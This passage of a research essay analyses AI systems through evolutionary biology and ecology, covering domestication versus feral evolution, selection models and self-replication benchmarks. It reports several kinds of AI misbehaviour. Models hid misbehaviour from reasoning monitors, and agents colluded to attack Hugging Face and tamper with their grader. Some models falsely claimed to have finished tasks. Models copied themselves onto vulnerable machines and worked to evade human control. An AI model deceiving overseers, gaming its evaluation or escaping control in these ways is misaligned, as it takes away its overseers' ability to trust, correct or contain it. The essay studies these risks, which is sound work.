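Boudry and Friederich consider this last difference the most important. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has regained that control. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Breeders made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. This selection satisfies Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, because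 breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Biologists disagree about what domestication is. Lord, Larson and colleagues argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (2025) that domestic species arose through more varied relationships than human control. House cats, most of which choose their own mates, are a poor fit for a definition based on human control. For AI, it is more useful to ask who decides which systems get copied and what those decisions reward.

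A clever system might also fool its breeder by hiding selfish traits until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness evolves. But selection does not need a selfish ancestor. In the Z80 experiment, the first programs were random bytes, yet later programs came to behave differently under test. Boudry and Friederich's stronger reply is that hidden selfishness would have to increase over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that.

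Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent machines would leave their evolution to chance, and expect them to design their successors deliberately. Even then, if several lineages designed their own successors, selection would continue, because the lineages whose designs spread faster would become more common.

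### Two markets for arithmetic

The experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* supports parts of both positions. Its 20 AI agents answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced it. Nobody told the agents how the market worked.

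The researchers ran each of these set-ups ten times.

| Set-up | Accuracy, first and last round | Average length of output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer costs 500 | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Each token of output costs 1 | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments; two random agents replaced per round | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

To break even, an agent in the first market had to be right at least 80 percent of the time, and an agent in the second had to answer in 100 tokens or fewer. A typical early agent in the second market lost about 209 a round, enough to bankrupt it within five rounds. The second market did not penalise mistakes, and agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so accuracy collapsed. Surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the second market's ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder.

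Accuracy also rose when selection was random, although not significantly. The model that rewrote the instructions may tend to produce ones that require more careful work. The decline under token charges is even larger when compared with random selection.

The market that punished errors produced useful agents, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. The market that charged for words produced agents that took payment for mostly wrong answers. This resembles the selfishness Hendrycks describes, although no agent had a selfish aim. Most companies pay for the computing their agents use, so pressure towards cheap answers is realistic. Whether that pressure lowers quality depends on whether customers can check the answers. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of task, and its agents could not trade or communicate.

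### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" ones. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates these with domestication and going feral, respectively. The two sides therefore largely agree about what would be dangerous, but disagree about how close that danger is and how safe breeding is in the meantime.

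Breeding cattle to give more milk doesn't make them better at outwitting the farmer, but selecting AI systems that solve harder problems may also favour those that are better at recognising a test or finding a way around a restriction. The NESS (2026), a science blog, notes that nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than humans.

Domestication also tends to make animals less able to live without people. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that it can limit an organism's ability to thrive in the wild, although some populations do return. But companies select AI agents for their ability to write software, run servers and handle money, which are the skills an agent would need to keep itself running. Selecting agents for usefulness may therefore also select for the ability to escape.

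Imperfect control could make this worse. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports the paper's comparison with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose an operator deletes 999 of every 1,000 unauthorised copies of an agent. If a surviving copy escaped because of something in its code, its descendants inherit the advantage and the next round of deletions works less well. If it survived by luck, its descendants are as easy to delete as before. Incomplete control therefore selects for escape only if copies differ in their ability to escape and pass that ability to their offspring. To prevent this, the paper recommends complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

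Neither scenario requires general intelligence. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't understand ants; it evolved this ability because flukes that changed the ants' behaviour left more offspring. The parasites in Tierra had only 45 instructions, yet they exploited longer and more complete programs. An AI agent could similarly spread by exploiting a predictable human habit, such as approving requests without reading them, without being cleverer than the people it exploits.

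### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS entitled "Domesticated, not feral". He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the paper's assessment of its closeness "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered on 2 July, and Boudry continued the argument on his blog, in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 trial runs have a 99 percent chance of missing the problem, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 disasters. Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected on outward behaviour for thousands of years. But a hidden flaw in a model is present in every copy, while a breeder's mistake affects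 one dog or one litter.

Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems that deceive people gain leverage over them, and could use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. Boudry replies that deception in biology benefits the deceiver. A moth with false eyes on its wings knows nothing about predators, but its genes become more common when the eyes fool them. He sees no such link in a language model, because fooling people doesn't affect whether it is copied. He thinks its apparent deception is an imitation of human behaviour, like a chatbot declaring love without romantic feelings.

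Boudry's claim is most convincing for a single conversation, since misleading one user rarely affects how often anyone copies the model. It is less convincing for tests before release. Developers keep the versions that pass, so a version that passes by deceiving its testers has more descendants. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training on scored behaviour selects for compliance that depends on whether the system expects to be evaluated. If so, deception benefits the lineage, as it does the moth's genes, even if the individual model wants nothing.

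One study and one incident show how scoring can encourage deception. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a study in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The paper also describes an incident in summer 2026, when OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in separate environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Some agents refused, or helped others without benefiting themselves.

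These cases show that training can produce deceptive behaviour within a single generation. Hendrycks's argument depends on deception increasing over generations because deceptive versions leave more copies, which these cases do not show.

Boudry also distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Animals have lasting drives tied to their own survival, whereas a program's goals are narrow and depend on its instructions. A model does nothing without a request. This description fits a language model better than an agent that works for days with its own notes and budget, but Boudry is right that long-running work does not by itself create a wish to survive.

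The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulation before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. For example, he blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, for avoidable blindness in children. Even so, he supports the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and expects that people would need docile AI systems to hunt down any feral ones.

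### Selection on parts instead of whole systems

Even if people stopped choosing carefully, selection might not produce anything like an animal's drive to survive. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that evolution and AI development select different things. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that dies leaves no further offspring, so self-preservation underlies every other ability. AI developers select weights, network designs, training methods and data by task performance, and nothing in this process rewards a particular system for continuing to exist.

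Drexler points to three further differences between AI development and biological evolution. A training run uses its errors to adjust the weights, while an organism that dies before reproducing passes nothing on. Useful designs spread between unrelated AI systems through publications and shared code, whereas bats had to evolve wings separately from birds. Many AI products also combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so there is no lasting individual to preserve.

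Selection on parts can still produce selfish wholes, as selection on genes has in animals. But an animal's genes mostly reach the next generation by the same route, so whatever keeps the animal alive until it breeds helps nearly all of them. The parts of an AI system can spread separately, as when a rival company's products use a network design after the system that introduced it has gone. Self-preservation becomes more likely if companies copy whole agents, along with their instructions and memories, according to how much each earns or how long it lasts. The market experiment did this on a small scale by copying the instructions of the agents that stayed in business.

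Drexler accepts that such drives are possible. Language models learn from texts by people who want to live and gain power, and they can reproduce those patterns when prompted by a situation. He also lists training methods, design choices and economic pressure as possible sources of self-preserving behaviour. His main worry is that people will select systems that please them too well. He blames social media programs that maximise engagement for addiction and political polarisation, even though these programs have no drive to survive.

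### Doing the task or following the rules

Brennan, Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of what selection favours, in which an agent must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. As in the model of wet and dry years, all copies face the same conditions, and only those that make the rewarded choice reproduce.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations. A lineage again grows fastest when its members match those odds, with 80 percent choosing the task and 20 percent following the rule. Each copy succeeds 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 percent for a copy that always chooses the task. But a lineage whose members always choose the task has only about an 11 percent chance of lasting ten generations. Selection in this model therefore favours a mixture of ruthless and obedient copies, in proportion to how often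 the environment rewards each.

Brennan and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. An agent that cares only about the task does best in a training environment that rewards nothing else, and its lineage dies out when conduct starts to matter. An agent with fixed weights gives the task a score T and the rule a score C, and chooses the task with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(C − T))

If a safety rule scores 5 and the task scores 2, the agent breaks the rule about 5 percent of the time. If the task scores 10, the agent breaks the rule more than 99 percent of the time, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. Giving safety a fixed weight among an agent's goals therefore fails when the stakes are high.

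The third agent learns from experience by counting how often its environment has rewarded each choice. In a simple version,

P = (1 + t)/(2 + t + h)

where t and h are the numbers of times the environment has rewarded the task and the rule. After 98 lessons from people that the rule comes first, P is 1 percent. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization, and proved that such an agent eventually matches whatever people reward.

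Later training can undo this socialization. If the agent then enters an environment that rewards only the task, P reaches 10 percent after 10 more lessons and 50 percent after 98. For an agent that began with 980 lessons from people, P would be 1.1 percent after 10 new lessons and would take 980 to reach 50 percent. Longer socialization therefore protects the rule for longer, though violations become more common well before the agent's usual choice changes. An agent that remembers only its last 50 lessons would lose all of its socialization after 50 new ones.

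Selection in this model also reproduces people's mistakes. If human graders accidentally reward rule-breaking in 5 percent of cases, the fastest-growing lineage breaks the rule in 5 percent of cases. A hard prohibition would prevent this because later experience cannot change it, but that also means experience could not correct a mistaken rule. *Norms at a Price* similarly recommends building systems that cannot take the most clearly forbidden actions, and using learned dispositions and oversight for the rest. Harsher punishment is not a safe substitute, because in a separate model by Lo and Zhao, penalties above a certain level favour systems that only appear aligned or that escape control.

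Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas only on small neural networks and warn that commercial language models may work differently. The 80/20 result also holds only if every copy faces the same conditions and a wrong choice leaves no offspring. But the model helps explain why Hendrycks and his critics, Boudry and Friederich, make different predictions. Hendrycks expects environments that mostly reward results, while Boudry and Friederich expect environments that also reward good conduct.

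### Evidence that would separate the positions

In terms of the Price equation, Hendrycks's argument implies a positive covariance between selfish traits and the number of copies a system leaves, while Boudry and Friederich's implies a covariance near zero or negative as long as people do the selecting. Researchers could test this directly by giving many related models the same tests for deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, then checking whether people copied, fine-tuned or deployed the models that showed more of these traits more often. The tests would have to be ones that developers had not used in selection, because otherwise the results would show only which models had learned to pass them.

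Such a study would need a control like the market experiment's random replacement, because a trait can become more common without selection. For example, later models are usually more capable and train on newer data, and either difference could change how often they deceive. A rise in deception across a model family would support Hendrycks's argument only if the more deceptive variants had left more descendants.

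Whether selfishness can build up under human control also depends on how developers respond when they find it. Boudry and Friederich's position would be stronger if developers repeatedly withdrew deceptive models despite strong sales. Evidence against it would include companies that kept releasing models with known faults because rivals were catching up, or faults that were removed from one version but kept returning in a form that the old tests missed.

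Drexler's argument leads to a different prediction because it depends on what companies copy. It would be less reassuring if companies began to copy whole agents, including their memories, according to how profitable the agents were. Researchers could then check whether agents from long-lived lines resisted replacement more than new agents did.

The share of AI copies that no person has approved could in principle measure how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but these show only that the systems have this ability, not that a population of them is evolving. In a second letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.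 They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines both the model and the whole system of agents around it.

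## Whether human and AI populations can coexist

An AI population could crowd people out without being selfish or deceptive, by using up land, energy and materials that people need. Ecologists have long studied when two species that use the same resources can both survive, and their equations give a first idea of what coexistence between people and machines would require.

### When competitors can live together

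In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled organism *Paramecium* on the same limited food supply, and one eliminated the other. According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that depend on exactly the same scarce resource cannot both persist at steady numbers, because the one that can survive on less of it reduces the supply below what the other needs to survive.

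Most species share only some of what they need. The standard equations for this case, written here for H people and M machines, are

dH/dt = g_H × H × (1 − (H + αM)/K_H)

dM/dt = g_M × M × (1 − (M + βH)/K_M)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. g_H and g_M are the populations' growth rates when they have plenty of room. K_H is the number of people the world could support without machines, and K_M is the number of machines it could support without people. Each machine takes up as much room as α people, and each person takes up as much room as β machines.

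The outcome depends on whether a small population of humans or machines can grow when the other is already at its carrying capacity. A few humans can increase if K_H > αK_M, and a few machines can increase if K_M > βK_H.

- If both conditions hold, people and machines coexist.
- If only the first holds, people displace the machines.
- If only the second holds, machines displace the people.
- If neither holds, the population with the head start usually wins.

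Suppose the world could support 10 billion people or 100 billion machines, and that α is 0.05 and β is 2. Both conditions hold, and the populations settle at about 5.6 billion people and 89 billion machines. Coexistence in this sense can still reduce the human population by almost half. If better technology then raises K_M above 200 billion, people die out, even though each machine takes no more from them than before. Growth rates do not appear in the conditions, so faster copying brings the result sooner without changing it, except in the last case.

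A machine can also help grow more food than it displaces. Its α is then negative, and people are better off with machines than without them. Whether people and machines can coexist therefore depends on what machines take from people, what they provide, and whether they continue to provide it.

### What people and machines both need

Humans and machines both need energy, land and materials, although machines do not need food or breathable air and people can live without computer chips. Even a resource that only one side uses may depend on a shared one. For example, machines do not need wheat, but a wheat field could hold solar panels instead.

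*Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines as two populations in one economy. Each supplies labour, uses goods and grows at a rate that depends on how much each member uses. Production also requires something in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and in an economy, unlike in nature, its owners can sell it to the highest bidder. If machines can pay more for it, its owners get richer, while people who live on wages find it harder to afford. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's warning that life could become unlivable for most people unless someone corrects this.

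The economics writer Noah Smith is more optimistic. He argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and its owners will use it where it is most valuable. But Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that Smith allows one exception, which is that if people can turn energy into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI.

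These limits may be far off, since people can still build many more power stations. However, a population grows about a thousandfold in ten doublings, so if machines multiplied freely, they would soon outgrow even a very large power supply.

### Butler's conjecture as a mathematical model

Lo and Zhao tested Butler's idea that dependence on people would make machines kind, and found that dependence is not enough. If one AI lineage keeps power stations running, the people it helps can also support rival lineages, so the helper does all the work while its rivals share the benefit. Helping spreads only if people treat helpful systems better than others.

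In the model, the copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. Such a failure happens with probability p in each cycle of training and deployment. Each copy is either helpful or self-directed, and a helpful copy gives up a fraction c of the resources it could have spent on replication. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people reward helpers. A lineage may also be able to restore itself. The average numbers of offspring are as follows.

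| Type of copy | Normal cycle | Cycle with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | m(1 − c) | sR + A |
| Self-directed | m | (1 − s)R + A |

Here m is the number of offspring a self-directed copy leaves in a normal cycle, R is the number human repair adds, and A is the number self-repair provides.

Helping works like insurance. Suppose people never make mistakes (s = 1) and the lineage cannot repair itself (A = 0). If a share f of the lineage's copies help, the lineage multiplies by m(1 − cf) in a normal cycle and by fR in a failure. Its long-run growth rate is

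p log(fR) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

which is highest when f = p/c. A lineage with no helpful copies grows faster at first but dies out at the first failure.

When people make mistakes and lineages can repair themselves, the favoured share of helpful copies becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/r)

where r = 2s − 1, and a = A/R is the ratio of self-repair to human repair. If the formula gives a negative number, no copies help, and if it gives more than 1, all of them do. The second term reflects the repairs that self-directed copies get by mistake. The third reflects self-repair, which makes human help less valuable.

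The next table gives the favoured share when p = 0.02 and c = 0.05. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often such failures happen or how much a helper gives up.

| Accuracy s | a = 0 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Even if the lineage cannot repair itself, helping disappears once accuracy falls below about 0.78. Helping also disappears if the lineage has a modest ability to repair itself. At s = 0.99, no copies help once self-repair reaches 39 percent of what people can provide.

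The formula assumes that people do nothing for helpful systems except repair them. If people also reward copies in normal cycles, with a bonus worth a fraction B of a copy's usual offspring, every copy helps as long as rB is at least c. In the example, at s = 0.99, a bonus of about 5.1 percent would be enough. Customers already pay for useful AI, so this may be the more realistic way to keep AI systems helpful. But a system that earns money by helping one customer may harm everyone else.

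### How the incentive can disappear

Suppose a lineage can also invest in its own backup systems. In the example, helping takes away 0.05 of a copy's normal offspring and adds 0.98R offspring after a failure, a return of 19.6R per unit given up. If backups return more than that per unit, the favoured strategy switches from helping to self-repair. The switch is abrupt because both serve the same purpose, so the more efficient one replaces the other completely.

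Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If the total amount of human repair is fixed, doubling the number of AI copies halves the repair available to each and so doubles a. Starting from a = 0.1, the favoured share in the example falls from 0.29 to 0.19 after one doubling and to zero after two. Lo and Zhao show that the loss is permanent if the lineages can keep growing without human repair. Otherwise, failures may shrink the AI population enough to make helping advantageous again. This argument applies to repairs that people have to make one at a time, but not to software patches, which can fix a million copies as easily as one.

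People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and those who don't bother can benefit just as much from helpful AI. In the example, with no self-repair, if some people judge systems with an accuracy of 0.99 and the rest reward them at random, helping disappears unless more than about 56 percent of people are careful judges. Lo and Zhao treat carelessness as an inherited trait and show that careful judges die out if they gain nothing extra. If they do gain, they can take over the population, but only if there are enough of them to begin with.

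Human inheritance is too slow to be the main danger, since people could stop checking within a few years. Focusing on inheritance also leaves out the usual solution to this kind of problem, which is for everyone to pay a public body to check.

### When some help is not enough

Even if AI systems keep helping people, they may not help enough. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity speeds up human population growth, self-directed activity slows it down, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If the effects can grow without limit, people survive in the long run only if the helpful share exceeds

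h/(b + h)

where b is the benefit of a unit of helpful activity and h is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If b and h are equal, at least half of AI activity has to be helpful. At s = 0.99 and a = 0.2, the favoured share of 0.19 is enough only if self-directed activity does less than about a quarter as much harm as helpful activity does good.

This condition applies when AI lineages can outgrow people without any human repair. People are safer when the lineages cannot repair themselves at all, because a shrinking human population can do less repair, and each failure destroys more of the AI population until people recover. In one simulation of this case, only 20 percent of AI activity was helpful, and the two populations rose and fell in turn.

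Chance matters most when AI lineages have an intermediate ability to repair themselves. Lo and Zhao simulated such lineages, assuming that a larger human population could do more repair work. In one of two runs with identical starting conditions, five failures in the first human generation held AI back long enough for people to multiply, which made helping them worthwhile and led to further human growth. The other run had only one early failure, so AI multiplied before helping became worthwhile, and the human population fell towards zero. In 52 percent of 1,000 random sequences of failures, the share of helpful AI reached the level people needed within ten human generations.

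Lo and Zhao tested how often the condition holds by drawing 400,000 random combinations of parameters. Without rewards in normal cycles or any self-repair, the favoured share was high enough in 2.4 percent of them. With a reward of 20 percent of normal offspring, it was high enough in 36.4 percent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they are not estimates of humanity's chances.

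### What happens after controls end

As long as people decide which AI systems run, they can block those that behave badly. In Lo and Zhao's example, blocking a system reduces the number of its offspring, and people misjudge one system in ten. Genuinely helpful systems outcompete the others only if blocking removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's offspring. If it removes less, self-directed behaviour remains more advantageous, and if it removes more, systems that only appear helpful are favoured.

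Even a well-chosen penalty stops working once AI systems can replicate without human permission. If people then treat helpful and self-directed systems alike, a helpful type that gives up 5 percent of its offspring in each cycle shrinks as a share of the population every cycle. If helpful copies start at 99 percent of the population, they still make up about 88 percent after 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao take to be roughly one human generation, but only about 37 percent after 100 cycles.

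The decline can be even slower if people keep rewarding helpful systems to some extent. In three simulated cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87 percent over the first human generation. It typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to approach its long-run values of 48, 38 and 20 percent. People judging the situation after 25 or 30 years would therefore probably conclude that AI had remained helpful.

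### Doubtful assumptions in the model

The formula for the favoured share assumes that each copy decides independently whether to help. Copies with the same weights would probably behave alike, so Lo and Zhao also analyse the extreme case in which every copy in a lineage makes the same choice. With the numbers used above and s = 0.99, all copies help if a is below about 0.076, and none do if it is higher. With no self-repair, accuracy has to be at least 0.93 for copies to help, compared with 0.78 when they decide independently. Lineages whose copies all make the same choice therefore help more than others while they depend almost entirely on people, but they stop helping much sooner as that dependence falls.

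The result also depends on how long a cycle lasts. A 2 percent chance of failure per year is about 0.5 percent per quarter. If helping still costs 5 percent per cycle, p/c falls from 0.4 to 0.1 when companies release models quarterly instead of yearly.

The people who restore a failed AI system are usually employees of the company that owns it, and they restore it because it makes money. Accuracy in the model's sense would then depend on how closely profit matches human benefit, and Butler's conjecture may hold only for the owners of AI systems.

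The model's biggest gap is that it does not limit how large the two populations can grow. In the outcome that Lo and Zhao call coexistence, both grow forever. Competition for land and energy decides the outcome in the ecological equations, but this model includes it only through the harm that self-directed systems do. Helpful systems also use land and energy, so a very large population of them could still displace people.

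### Mutual benefit and bargaining

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, argues that people and AI can have a stable relationship of this kind under suitable rules. He defines a single score for society that rises with safety, mutual benefit, the ability to undo mistakes and room for AI to develop, and falls with conflict.

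Chakraborty simulated a simplified version from 1,225 starting points, which differed in how developed AI was and how strong its governance was. People and AI coexisted in 52.5 percent of runs, AI dominated in 40.5 percent, and 7.0 percent got stuck in a state that brought little benefit. Most runs that began with highly developed AI ended in domination. An index of coexistence was 0.99 with moderate governance, 0.32 with none and 0.35 with too much.

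These results depend on the strong assumption in Chakraborty's theory that society always moves in the direction that raises the shared score fastest, so no one can gain by making everyone else worse off. In Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, a lineage spreads according to its own growth, regardless of the effect on the common good. Chakraborty's simulations can show which policies might help a society that already pursues a common goal, but they cannot show whether competing companies and AI lineages would pursue one.

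Mohseni treats the relationship between people and AI as a bargain. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output it could still produce without people. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that does not care about people gives up at most a share 1 − θ of all resources in return for their cooperation. Trade can therefore leave both sides better off only while θ is below 0.8. If resources become 20 times as productive, the limit rises to 0.95. Once θ reaches 1, no such bargain exists, however productive resources become.

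Even below the limit, people might get a bad deal, since a party with strong bargaining power only has to offer the least the other side would accept. People's share would rise, to 1 − θ at most, if AI systems competed for human partners, but it would fall if people competed to supply the same thing, unless they acted together.

Two cases from Mohseni show what can happen when a partner becomes unnecessary. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that usually supply its energy, after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. In the United States, most of the horse and mule population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, because people had less reason to breed the animals, not because tractors competed with them for food. Humans do not need anyone's permission to have children, so they would be more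 likely to lose out through lost income and rising prices.

A powerful AI might also leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing, but expects an AI with unlimited goals to compete with people for land and energy. Whether AI systems will have such goals is uncertain. If their goals are limited, economic growth could let them leave people well off using a very small share of their resources.

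An AI that cares about people would share with them without needing anything in return, but less generous variants could displace it. If generous variants leave people a share x of their resources, variants that leave nothing will spread unless the average penalty they face is at least x. For example, if x is 10 percent and monitors catch half of the selfish variants, the penalty has to take at least 20 percent of an offender's resources. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they become less reliable as selfish variants spread. Suppose the penalty is 40 percent, and monitors catch half of offenders when selfish variants are rare but only a quarter when they make up half of the population. Selfish variants then die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above it.

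### Merging into one individual

All these models assume that people and AI remain separate populations. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) suggests that they might merge into a unit that evolves as a whole. Something similar happened in the ancestors of all plants and animals, when two kinds of microbe formed a partnership and one became the mitochondria of the other's descendants. The two now reproduce together, so neither can gain in the long run by destroying the other.

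The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what two biologists see as early signs of humans and AI merging into a new organism. AI influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. However, cities and money have also changed whom people marry and how they live, without forming a new organism with them.

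Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets a stricter test, under which the combination of people and AI must itself meet Lewontin's three conditions. Rainey considers three routes.

1. AI systems that do not reproduce could become a permanent part of society and affect which people thrive. This would change human evolution, but no combined unit would reproduce.
2. AI lineages that reproduce on their own could become closely tied to people, as partner species do in nature.
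3. Children could inherit AI from their parents. In an example from Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices.

The third route would remove much of the conflict between people and machines. An AI lineage that could reproduce only through one human family would disappear if that family died out, and would spread if it helped the family raise more children.

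AI does not spread this way today. Millions of unrelated people use the same few models, and children do not inherit their parents' versions, so any advantage a person gains from a particular AI system does not pass specifically to their children. With 25 to 120 AI generations in each human generation, an inherited assistant would also be long out of date by the time a child grew up. Families would want to replace it, which would break the line of inheritance unless a law or custom prevented them.

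Even a successful merger might not leave people in charge. Mitochondria lost most of their genes, and control of the cell passed to the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in the position of the mitochondria, even though they created AI. Hochberg considers such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because the partners in many earlier mergers also lost some independence, and those mergers led to more stable forms of life. But a more stable whole can leave its parts worse off. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that people and AI could evolve as one unit without having one mind.

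Businesses might merge with AI much sooner than families do. Businesses compete, but they rarely produce new businesses that closely resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company's knowledge, training methods and decision rules were stored in an AI system. Its owners could copy that system into a new company, which would recruit its own staff. Such companies could multiply far faster than human families. But each new company would inherit the AI and not the people, so selection would favour systems that work well with whatever staff they can hire. The AI's success would not depend on the survival of any particular group of people.

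## What AI systems still need people for

In Lo and Zhao's model and in Mohseni's, AI systems lose their reason to help people once they can manage without human help. In late 2026, AI systems can do a growing share of the work done on computers, but people still build, power and repair the computers.

| Step | Who does it in late 2026 | What AI systems can do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Companies for their private models, anyone for models that are free to download | Copy files they can reach |
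| Finding computers to run on | Companies, which buy or rent them | Set up rented servers; in tests, take over poorly protected machines |
| Paying for them | Customers and investors | Send payments; in tests, persuade a few simulated people to give money |
| Staying in operation | Engineers, with AI tools | Restart programs and fix software; keeping unauthorised copies running was a weak point in 2025 tests |
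| Training an improved successor | Researchers and engineers, with AI writing much of the code | Rewrite their own scaffolds, fine-tune small models |
| Making chips | Specialised factories | Help engineers with design |
| Supplying power | Power companies and builders | Help with planning and control software |
| Repairing hardware | Technicians | Move work away from a broken machine |

### Tests of self-replication

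In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the first four steps, which are abilities that a model would need to spread across the internet on its own.

- Obtaining weights: getting its own weights out of a protected system.
- Replicating onto compute: installing itself on new computers.
- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run the copies.
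- Persistence: keeping access to those computers and avoiding human control for a long time.

AISI tested seven leading models on RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks and charted the results of the best five. The strongest model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when given the hardest versions. The models were good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency. They all failed the identity checks that banks use, and they struggled to get weights past realistic security or to set up copies that kept running. AISI concluded that they posed no immediate threat of replicating on their own.

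AISI designed the tests to detect when a model is unable to replicate. A model that cannot do one of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do each task separately might still fail to do them in sequence. Failures are not conclusive either, because some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

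AISI's first report on AI trends, which covers 11 of the 20 groups, found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models passed 60 percent by summer 2025. Models were still better at getting money and computers than at installing themselves on computers and staying there. If a model had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts. Ten attempts would give it a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if failures did not alert anyone. *SOCK* (2025), a separate benchmark for self-replication, also found significant obstacles, including models' trouble retaining earlier information and making decisions as a group.

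Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, describes a May 2026 experiment by Palisade Research. Two freely downloadable models made working copies of themselves on other computers in 19 and 33 percent of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 installed such a model in 81 percent. The target computers contained deliberately planted security flaws. Outside experts were less alarmed than the researchers, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, considered the experiment a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks, which the researchers had told the models to carry out. He thought criminals using AI agents were the more realistic danger, because the strongest models need too much hardware to spread this way. Even in the experiment, one copy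 was about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to send at 100 megabits per second.

*Personality self-replicators* describes a way around the size problem. Some agents, such as those built with the OpenClaw framework, are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes, more than two million times smaller. But the text does nothing until a model reads it. The copy therefore needs either a computer that can run a free model or an account with a company that sells access to one, and the company can close that account.

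### Anthropic's warning

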